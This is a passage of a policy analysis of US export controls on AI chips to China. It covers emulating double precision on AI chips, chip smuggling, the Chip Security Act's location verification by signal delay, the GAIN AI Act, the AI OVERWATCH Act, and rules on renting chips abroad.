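The think tank counted a format called TF32 as single precision, though it uses only 19 bits. At the H20's true 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second, about 4,500 chips would reach the single-precision limit. That many would still fit, so the think tank's argument holds. But reaching 100 petaflops in double precision would take 100,000 H20s. The supercomputers in question were AI clusters, which would have been a very inefficient way for a nuclear weapons designer to do double-precision physics.

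### Can AI chips do the physics anyway?

Defenders of the AI threshold can reply that fast low-precision chips can imitate double precision. The usual method cuts each 64-bit number into slices, multiplies the slices as small whole numbers and adds up the results. With eight slices per number, a full multiplication needs 64 smaller ones, but the program can skip those too small to affect the answer, which leaves:

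8 × 9 ÷ 2 = 36 multiplications

The B200 can do 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, enough to emulate about 125 trillion double-precision operations per second. That is nearly twice the H200's built-in double-precision speed on matrix calculations. The actual figure would be lower because splitting the numbers and adding the results also takes time, though newer methods need fewer multiplications.

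The B300 gains much less from this because Nvidia also cut its speed on 8-bit whole numbers, to about 154 trillion operations a second by Lockwood's figures. The same method would give it only about 4 trillion double-precision operations a second. It could instead use 8-bit floating-point numbers, which it still handles at 4,500 trillion operations a second, but each holds only about four useful bits, so the method would need 14 slices and 105 multiplications. That would yield roughly 43 trillion double-precision operations a second, far more than the chip's built-in 1.25 trillion but still fewer than the H200 can manage.

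Emulation therefore works well for programs that mostly multiply large matrices. It helps much less with programs that update a grid cell by cell, because tensor cores are hard to use for that and memory is often the bottleneck. Simulations of explosions and airflow do a lot of these grid updates, though some also solve large matrix problems.

The other reply is that AI models can stand in for simulation. A model trained on the results of many past simulations can predict the result of a new one in a fraction of the time. This already works for weather. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip and beat a leading conventional forecast on most measures. A missile designer could use a similar model to test thousands of shapes, then run a full simulation of the best few. BIS moved towards this argument in October 2023, when it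 said that AI models could improve the design of weapons.

The argument is strong for hypersonic missiles and submarines, whose designers can test parts and prototypes, but weaker for nuclear warheads. GraphCast was trained on about 40 years of global weather records, whereas China has declared only 45 nuclear tests. Most of the training data for a warhead model would have to come from conventional simulations, and designers would have little reason to trust the model on a design unlike those in the data. A laboratory that wanted to work this way would need good double-precision performance to generate the data and good low-precision performance to train the model, both of which the H200 offers.

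Hawks who want a ban on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200 and B300, can still defend it by pointing to what the PLA might do with AI. If they also want to slow China's weapons simulations, they need a limit on double-precision speed. The US government's older controls on computers already use a measure that would suit such a limit, "adjusted peak performance", which counts operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. But under the January 2026 rule, exporters report a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but not its double-precision speed.

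## How the Chip Security Act would track exported chips

An exporter has to tell BIS who will use an AI chip and where, but BIS has few ways to check afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress as saying BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips. This would make the existing limits on sales to China harder to evade, but would not change which chips companies may sell there. The act's value therefore depends partly on how common smuggling is.

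### How much smuggling there is

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. The Center for a New American Security estimates 140,000 for 2024, the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives only the 140,000 figure and values the chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each.

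Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the same prices, that is 20,000 to 28,000 chips, or roughly 80,000 to 110,000 a year if the rate held. This is only a rough check because the two figures cover different periods, but it suggests that the bottom of the range is too low.

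Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. By the time anyone asks questions, the shell company has often disappeared.

American prosecutors have brought some large cases. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The administration opened H200 sales to China the same day. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that the group showed inspectors dummy machines.

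The Texas case involved perhaps 3,200 to 4,400 chips, about 3 percent of the middle estimate for 2024. Either prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade or the estimate is too high, and the court cases can't show which.

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that the House Select Committee has been investigating, could matter much more. Moolenaar says it obtained $12 billion worth of chips, which would be 240,000 to 330,000 chips at $36,000 to $50,000 each. If half of them went to China, that would rival the middle estimate of all smuggling in 2024. But Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia is still investigating after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, and the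 Justice Department is also investigating.

On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the hearing, he conceded to Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

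Huang was more careful in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), where he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. That could be true even if many chips reached China, because it is a claim about what Nvidia believed. A Republican senator has therefore demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

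Huang's admission makes smuggling hard to deny, but people can still disagree about how much of it the bill would stop.

### The bill of May 2025

Cotton's original text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), covers the chips in BIS's control-list entry for advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and similar products in related entries. It would have covered a few very fast gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, whose TPP of about 5,300 is just over the main threshold.

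Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require location verification on every covered product before anyone exported it or moved it between or within foreign countries. The bill would allow any verification technique that is "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. The rule would apply equally to chips going to Britain and to Malaysia, but it would not cover a chip already abroad until someone moved it again.

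The bill would also require anyone who holds an export licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to a different user or has been the target of tampering. This would help mainly against careless exporters, because a smuggler will not report himself and a company that avoids looking into its customers may never obtain credible information.

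Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments would have to study further security mechanisms, including ways to check what work a chip is doing and to change how a smuggled chip functions. If the Commerce Secretary found any of them appropriate, exporters would have to adopt them within two years of the study.

The bill opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. It says that American technology should be the foundation of AI around the world, that supplying allies earns goodwill, and that protecting chips from diversion and theft would help American competitiveness and national security. It adds that better tracking might let the United States relax its controls and send larger shipments to more countries. It does not mention China, the PLA, surveillance or AGI.

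Much of this would suit someone who wants to export more chips, such as David Sacks. People who have no view on AGI, or who doubt that the PLA gains anything from Nvidia's chips, could agree with all of it.

Members who promote the bill give the military reason for it themselves. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, Brian Mast said that exporters need confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). He also said the bill was about winning an AI arms race. Moolenaar's statement was about defending America's advantage in semiconductors and protecting jobs (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*).

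### What changed in the later texts

Sponsors loosened the bill considerably over the next year. The table compares the May 2025 text with two later versions from the U.S. House, the July *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) and the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga filed in June to amend the annual defence bill.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
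|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification, method left open | Audits, company certifications, signal checks or others | The same, and Commerce may vary them by region and company |
| Duty to report diversion or tampering | Yes | Yes | Commerce may impose one |
| Further mechanisms | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them |
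| Kill switches and new hardware | Study of ways to alter smuggled chips | Not mandated | Not mandated |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 7 days' notice to Congress | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| China or the PLA | Neither | Mentions diversion to China | Annual report on the PLA Rocket Force |

The July draft's most important change is to the methods it accepts. An exporter could meet the requirement without tracking software, through periodic inspections at the buyer's site. An American company that kept continuous and secure control of its chips could instead certify that none were missing. These options make sense for a company such as Microsoft, which runs its own data centres abroad, and for secure sites that have no internet connection. Inspections would do less to stop a distributor that shows inspectors the right number of machines and ships them the following week.

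Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text the Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 does not require periodic inspections to be random or at short notice. A buyer may therefore have time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection does not require legal expertise, and the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that the concern is practical.

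The June amendment also weakens the main requirement. The March text, which Rehman quotes, would have made Commerce require reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The amended text would make Commerce require them only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself sends to Congress. If Commerce recommended nothing stronger than certifications, the law would apparently require only those.

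The June timetable has more steps. If the president signed the amendment into law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. Rehman complains that very powerful AI will arrive before some of the bill's deadlines. Anyone who shares that forecast has good reason to be alarmed by the delay, but an extra six months matters much less than whether the final rule works if the concern is a PLA that will be buying chips for decades.

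Several other changes help chip companies. The June text leaves out chips not meant for data centres, so the RTX 4090 is no longer covered. It also does not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive any requirement under a demanding test that it would apply itself. It would have to find that tracking placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that tracking was inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with foreign chips that escape the rule.

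An addition to the bill would require the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress every year on how the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, uses AI and exploits American and allied semiconductors. The report would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. An official account of what one branch uses could fill a large gap in the evidence for judging the hawks' case.

### How signal delay limits a chip's location

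The best-known way to check a chip's location is to measure how long a signal takes to reach it. GPS works poorly for locating chips because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves the chip's identity. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is close to the server.

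In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so only half of the round trip counts:

maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 5 = 1,000 kilometres away.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, where the chip should be. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen. Even if part of the signal travelled by radio, which is about 50% faster than light in fibre, the chip could be at most 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, which still rules out Shenzhen.

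Nearly all the errors make a chip seem further away than it is, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A slow reply is therefore a reason to test again or send an inspector. It doesn't prove that the chip is in China, since the chip could be in Singapore on a busy network.

The method works less well near China's borders. Shenzhen is less than 900 kilometres from Hanoi, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Hanoi in 10 milliseconds could still be in Shenzhen. The nearest part of China is only about 140 kilometres from Hanoi, so the chip would have to reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it is outside China. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). At that distance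 the round trip takes 0.8 milliseconds, so this precision requires a nearby landmark and very little other delay.

IAPS's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that delay-based checks were the most promising option. They are less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and IAPS found that developers could probably add them fairly cheaply with software alone. Researchers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

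Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the software update would cost under $1 million. IAPS also estimates that 100 to 500 landmark servers would be needed at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the $5 billion to $7 billion worth of chips that smugglers may have moved in 2024.

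CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET still prefers signal checks, backed by physical inspections, to the alternatives it examined, including video inspections and inventory software. It recommends letting companies try different methods at first, which partly supports the looser 2026 text. It also wants one body made responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent operator to run the servers.

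### What a location check would miss

A chip that its owner never connects to the internet cannot reply. BIS can infer from the missing reply that something may be wrong, but not where the chip is. The method also works only if the chip's key stays secret and the reply comes from the chip itself. CSET therefore expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but does not present it as a barrier to smuggling.

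Leads would still be valuable because BIS has very few people to follow chips through many countries, and a list of machines that have stopped responding would show them where to look first. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that officials now sometimes hide tracking devices in shipments they already suspect, but a device in a box can only show where the box went. With signal checks, investigators could have found out which of Megaspeed's chips were still responding from its data centres without waiting for the company to let them in.

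A bigger limitation, at least for the military argument, is that location checks don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases, and it would not stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad.

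The location checks could also miss transfers within China. If an approved Chinese buyer passed some of its H200s to a PLA laboratory across town, the chips would still appear to be in the right city. The May 2025 bill at least required licence holders to report a change of user. The June 2026 amendment focuses mostly on whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another that Commerce names. It would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's current user, but does not require it to.

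The bill would probably be most effective against large shipments of banned chips to Chinese data centres, where thousands of machines would fail to respond to location checks or respond too slowly. It would be less effective against the eight- and 16-chip orders that appear in PLA tenders, and would do almost nothing about chips that are in China legally. Mast's hope of keeping chips from the Chinese military depends much more on which sales BIS licenses than on this bill.

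### The backdoor dispute

Opponents say the tracking would make American chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that under the original bill, attackers who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might be able to locate or even disable chips in sensitive government and military systems. It compared the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip the next year, and hardly anyone adopted it.

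The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip gave the government access to the content of messages, whereas a location check measures only how long a chip takes to respond. Nvidia's chips can already prove their identity to a remote computer, and cloud companies use this feature. This is a fairly good answer because a program that signs a short message, though it can contain mistakes like any new software, is a much smaller target than a device designed to let outsiders read private conversations.

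The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's worry about kill switches was reasonable when it raised it, because the May 2025 bill directed officials to study ways to change how smuggled chips function, and a remote shutdown would be an obvious candidate. Sponsors responded in the July draft, which says that nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (to stop a chip from working outside an approved area) or location hardware on the chip. The June 2026 amendment keeps similar language and no longer lists ways to alter smuggled chips among the subjects to study.

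The bill's defenders overstate this concession. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the bill only stops short of directing Commerce to require them. The June text also states that it does not limit Commerce's other enforcement powers, so foreign buyers have no guarantee that Commerce will never ask for a kill switch. The sponsors could reassure them by adding a ban.

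The group's answer on privacy has a similar weakness. It says companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Commerce might never build its own register of chips, but every version of the bill in the table lets the Secretary verify the location and ownership of exported chips, keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and demand the information needed for that record.

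In the summer of 2025, after Cotton and Huizenga introduced the bill, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that both are a bad idea. Transformer notes that signal checks require neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. It describes Nvidia's underlying concern as commercial, since foreign customers who distrust American chips may buy elsewhere.

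Hawks need not mind if tracking puts off Chinese buyers, because they would rather not sell to them anyway. Losing the trust of buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia would be a real problem, especially for a bill that opens with praise for the spread of American technology. The sponsors reply that tracking would help sales there, since Washington could approve larger shipments to countries it now considers risky. That is plausible, but neither the original bill nor the June amendment requires Commerce to approve anything. Both only call for it to recommend where controls might become more flexible.

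### What Nvidia can already do

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. The working demonstration on H100s makes his account easy to believe, although he is promoting the bill.

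In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across different data centres. The data could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters at the time but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

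Customers choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence. An honest cloud company might use it to notice that a rack of servers has gone missing, but a shell company that plans to relabel its chips and send them to Shenzhen won't install it. To catch that company, Nvidia or the government would have to require some form of checking as a condition of the sale.

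## From the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defence bill

Location checks would help BIS find chips, but BIS would still decide which chips China may buy. Hawks tried to influence those decisions in 2025 by backing the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy a chip before Chinese customers could. After it failed, they turned in 2026 to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales to China and temporarily ban the most powerful chips.

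### American buyers first

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the House version, H.R. 5885, on 31 October 2025. The bill, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would require anyone applying for a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a "country of concern" to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal, which normally means a right to buy goods before the seller offers them to someone else. BIS would have to reject any application without the certificate. The countries of concern are mostly those under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would count as Chinese.

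The bill's definition of the right goes well beyond the normal one. The exporter would have to:

- advertise the chips publicly for at least 15 days
- give preference to any American who asks for some of them on the terms offered and takes "material steps" to buy them within 15 business days
- have no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one
- have no reason to foresee that the sale will cause a backlog, or take production capacity away from American customers, in the next 12 months
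- give foreign buyers no better price or terms than Americans get

The bill also covers more chips than BIS's thresholds do, because it adds a test for memory bandwidth. Any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more would need a licence, including the H20, which falls below BIS's thresholds. This would largely fix the flaw that Torres raised at the June 2025 hearing.

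### One order, step by step

Suppose Nvidia agrees to sell a Chinese cloud company 10,000 H200s at $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. It has to offer them to Americans before it applies for the licence, so it publishes a notice on 1 March. BIS's regulations would determine how much of the deal the notice has to disclose.

On 10 March a start-up in Texas asks for 2,000 of the chips at the same price. It has until 31 March to take a material step, such as paying a deposit. If it does, Nvidia can sell the Chinese company at most 8,000. Otherwise, BIS's regulations would determine when Nvidia may go ahead with the full order. If several American companies want the same chips, BIS may not choose between them.

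Nvidia then has to check for a backlog, which the bill defines as a documented request from any American buyer that the seller cannot fill within normal delivery times. Suppose a university ordered 64 H200s last year and Nvidia is late in delivering them. Nvidia could not honestly sign the certificate, so the university's order for 64 chips would hold up all 8,000 of the Chinese company's. During a shortage, this condition could amount to a ban, and it matters much more than the 15-day notice.

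It also applies to "comparable" chips. If BIS decided that the B200 was comparable to the H200, a backlog of American orders for B200s would block sales of H200s to China.

If there is no backlog, Nvidia can apply in April. BIS would then review the application in the usual way and could still refuse it.

### Trusted American companies

H.R. 5885 would loosen one set of controls. An American company that BIS designated as trusted could send chips to a country that is not of concern without the usual licence, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. The company would need good security, an annual audit or attestation, and at least half of its computing power in the United States. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of the company.

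The exemption would be valuable to a company such as Microsoft, which builds data centres around the world and publicly supported the bill. But it depends on who owns the chips, and the bill does not mention who may rent them. A trusted company could apparently put chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer, unless BIS's regulations prevented it.

### What changed between September and October 2025

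Moolenaar had proposed a different version in September as an amendment to the House defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) includes a policy statement that the Commerce Department should deny licences for the most powerful AI chips, "including such chips with a total processing power of 4,800 or above". For weaker chips, it recommends restricting sales to countries of concern while Americans are waiting for the same chips.

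| | Moolenaar's amendment, September 2025 | H.R. 5885, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more | Deny licences | No statement |
| Sales that need a licence | To all but certain partner countries | To companies from countries of concern |
| Time for American buyers | 15 business days to ask | 15 days to ask, then 15 business days to act |
| Notice must include | Price and quantity | Whatever BIS requires |
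| Forecast of backlogs | No time limit | 12 months |
| Exemption for trusted US companies | No | Yes |
| Chips not meant for data centres | Covered | Not covered |

The policy statement would have had no legal force, but it shows what Moolenaar wanted. The H200's TPP is well above the figure he chose, so a Commerce Department that followed the statement would not have licensed the chip for China. H.R. 5885 has no such statement and would let China buy H200s if BIS agreed and Americans had been given the first chance to buy them.

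The Senate included a version of the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill it passed in October 2025. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) describes the Senate and House requirements as essentially the same. The passages it quotes from the Senate version, about backlogs and what an exporter can "reasonably foresee", appear almost word for word in H.R. 5885. Moolenaar's amendment had a stricter test that omitted "reasonably", so the House sponsors seem to have moved towards the Senate's text.

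### An argument about scarcity

H.R. 5885 contains no findings, but Moolenaar's amendment explains the reasoning for the policy. It says that demand for advanced chips far exceeds supply, that Americans wait many months for them, and that chips made for embargoed countries use up factory capacity that could serve Americans. It singles out small businesses, start-ups and universities as groups the policy should help.

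The amendment never mentions China, the PLA, surveillance or AGI. The word "military" appears only in its definition of a country of concern, which covers countries that host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed state.

Someone with no view on AGI or the Chinese military could easily accept this argument, since they would only have to think that American companies should serve American customers first. But it only justifies making China wait until there are enough chips for everyone. A person worried about the PLA would want to keep the chips from China even if Nvidia had plenty. Moolenaar evidently wanted that too, at least for the most powerful chips, but the scarcity argument was probably more persuasive to colleagues who care more about business than about China.

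### Was there a shortage?

Nvidia objected in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve other countries, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Brookings agrees that chips were not the main constraint. In October 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, told investors that "maybe the bottleneck is power". Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that her company had been short of space or power rather than chips.

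Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest buyers, though, and suppliers tend to favour large customers. A university might wait months for 64 chips while Microsoft had more than it could plug in. The two executives' remarks are therefore weak evidence about the smaller buyers the sponsors said they wanted to help.

Nvidia's objection also has an awkward implication. If it never keeps Americans waiting, it could sign the certificate fairly easily.

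The remaining problems would come from disclosure and uncertainty, Brookings' main concerns. A Chinese buyer would know that it might negotiate a deal and then lose the chips to an American buyer. Foreign chipmakers could read the public notices and use them in their own negotiations. An exporter might also make an honest forecast that turns out wrong because a supplier's factory has problems, and an official might then decide that the exporter should have foreseen the backlog.

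H.R. 5885 partly addresses the last concern by judging exporters on the material information they had at the time. It also requires BIS to consult the public and issue guidance on backlogs and on American requests made in bad faith. It does less to address the concern about disclosure, because Americans cannot buy chips that they don't know are for sale. Hawks might not mind if disclosure put off Chinese buyers, but they could then hardly present the bill as being only about fair access for Americans.

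Congressional negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025, after Nvidia had lobbied against it with the White House's support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The administration announced the H200 sales at about the same time.

Part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act survived in BIS's January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to show that H200 sales to China will not delay American orders. BIS can change that condition at any time, whereas only Congress could have changed the Act.

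### Reviewing chips like arms sales

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in response to the H200 decision. The administration would have to notify Congress before approving sales of advanced AI chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or the Maduro regime in Venezuela. Congress would then have 30 days to review a sale and could block it with a joint resolution of disapproval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Unlike the GAIN AI Act, the bill has an explicitly military purpose. One of the key provisions in the committee's summary, "No Chips for Adversary Militaries", requires verifiable safeguards.

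The review would apply to chips at least as capable as the H20, Bloomberg Government reported. The bill's text bars BIS from issuing a general licence, which would approve many sales at once, so BIS would have to send Congress a certification for each licence. The House bill would also have cancelled existing approvals and exempted some American companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*.

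The model for this is the Arms Export Control Act, under which the president notifies Congress of large arms sales, usually 30 days in advance. Congress can pass a resolution against a sale, but the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 both chambers passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. A president who wants to sell chips to China would presumably do the same.

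The review could still be useful. Officials may be more careful about a licence if they know Mast will read it, and a company might drop a sale to avoid the publicity. Committee leaders also often delay arms sales by objecting before the formal notice, though the administration allows this by custom and might not do the same for chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) endorsed it the same day, arguing that America's lead in AI chips is critical to national security. The Senate version followed on 30 April, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026).

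### What Congress would have seen

The Foreign Affairs Committee has since published a list that shows what such a review might involve. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. That is about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approved total is close to Khawam's estimate of what the January rule would allow.

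The approvals covered 21 applications, or about 42,000 chips each on average. Congress could easily look at that many one by one.

| Company | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All companies with Chinese ties | 879,868 |

The Pentagon now lists the four named companies, which together received 31 percent of the approved chips, as Chinese military companies. However, it added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after these approvals. Tencent was already on the list, so its 150,000 chips are the best evidence that BIS was willing to license companies the Pentagon had already listed.

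Approved chips were not necessarily delivered. In November Nvidia said it had made only limited H200 shipments, all authorised by BIS, and had stopped sending the chips to China.

A 30-day review would let Congress object to Tencent as a customer, but it would reveal little about what happened to the chips afterwards. If Tencent passed 1 percent of its 150,000 chips to the PLA, the PLA would get 1,500, about 27 times as many as C4ADS found in half a year of purchases by universities and institutes. Nothing suggests that Tencent has done this, but hawks who think it might would do better to ask for a ban than a review.

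### The version in the Senate defence bill

In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. This version includes a ban, which the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) describes as affirming Trump's policy of keeping the most advanced AI chips from countries of concern and extending it for 18 months. In practice, the ban would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China.

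For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not:

- undermine American supply or divert the world's chip-factory capacity
- violate existing controls on users and uses
- help unauthorised people use chips remotely

The first of these is the GAIN AI Act's scarcity argument, except that the government would sign the certificate instead of the seller. That removes some of the problems Brookings raised, since Nvidia would no longer have to advertise its Chinese deals or risk penalties for a bad forecast. It also means American customers would get no right to buy the chips.

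Banks promoted the bill mainly as a military measure. He said the winner of the AI race would "determine the future of global military superiority", a claim that combines the PLA argument with a forecast about how much AI will matter.

BIS already reviews Blackwell exports to China under a presumption of denial, so the ban would change very little at first. It is still the strongest part of the bill because it would stop the administration from reversing that policy and would bind the president without Congress having to pass a resolution and override a veto each time.

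If the president signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until about the end of June 2028. Someone who expects AGI by then would see this as covering the most important period. Congress could renew the ban, but 18 months is very short if the concern is a military rivalry that could last decades. The length may simply be a compromise, since Banks could present an 18-month extension of Trump's policy as support for the president.

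The House amendment that Mast filed in June would let the Commerce Department add or change the technical thresholds that determine which chips the bill covers, two years after it sends Congress an AI strategy (House Rules Committee, 2026). The department would have to consult Congress first, and the changes could not harm national security. H.R. 5885 would have let BIS only add new thresholds. The power to change existing ones could keep the rules sensible as chips improve, but a future administration could also use it to allow more chip exports.

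### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Ordinary export controls do little to restrict chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such rentals under export-control law, but the Senate did not immediately act on it.

BIS then issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The licence is for the hardware, so BIS does not have to regulate cloud services directly.

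The rule addresses a problem that location checks would not detect. According to PBS News, Megaspeed uses advanced chips to supply computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. If so, many of its chips may have helped Chinese developers without leaving South-East Asia.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited the new rule as a reason for Congress not to act further. He told CNBC on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the government had curtailed remote access. Hawks still want to put the restrictions into law. The Senate's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act includes language on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, which Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supports, according to Faisal.

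The China hawks in Congress have good reason not to rely on a BIS rule for remote access. The administration reversed its H20 ban within months, and it could drop this rule just as quickly.

Controls on overseas data centres would mostly affect companies that train large models, because those companies need the most computing power. The controls might do little about the PLA's own rentals. Paratera, which won the PLA contract for GPU time, is a Chinese company, and if its chips are in China, the controls would not cover them.

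### The machines that make chips

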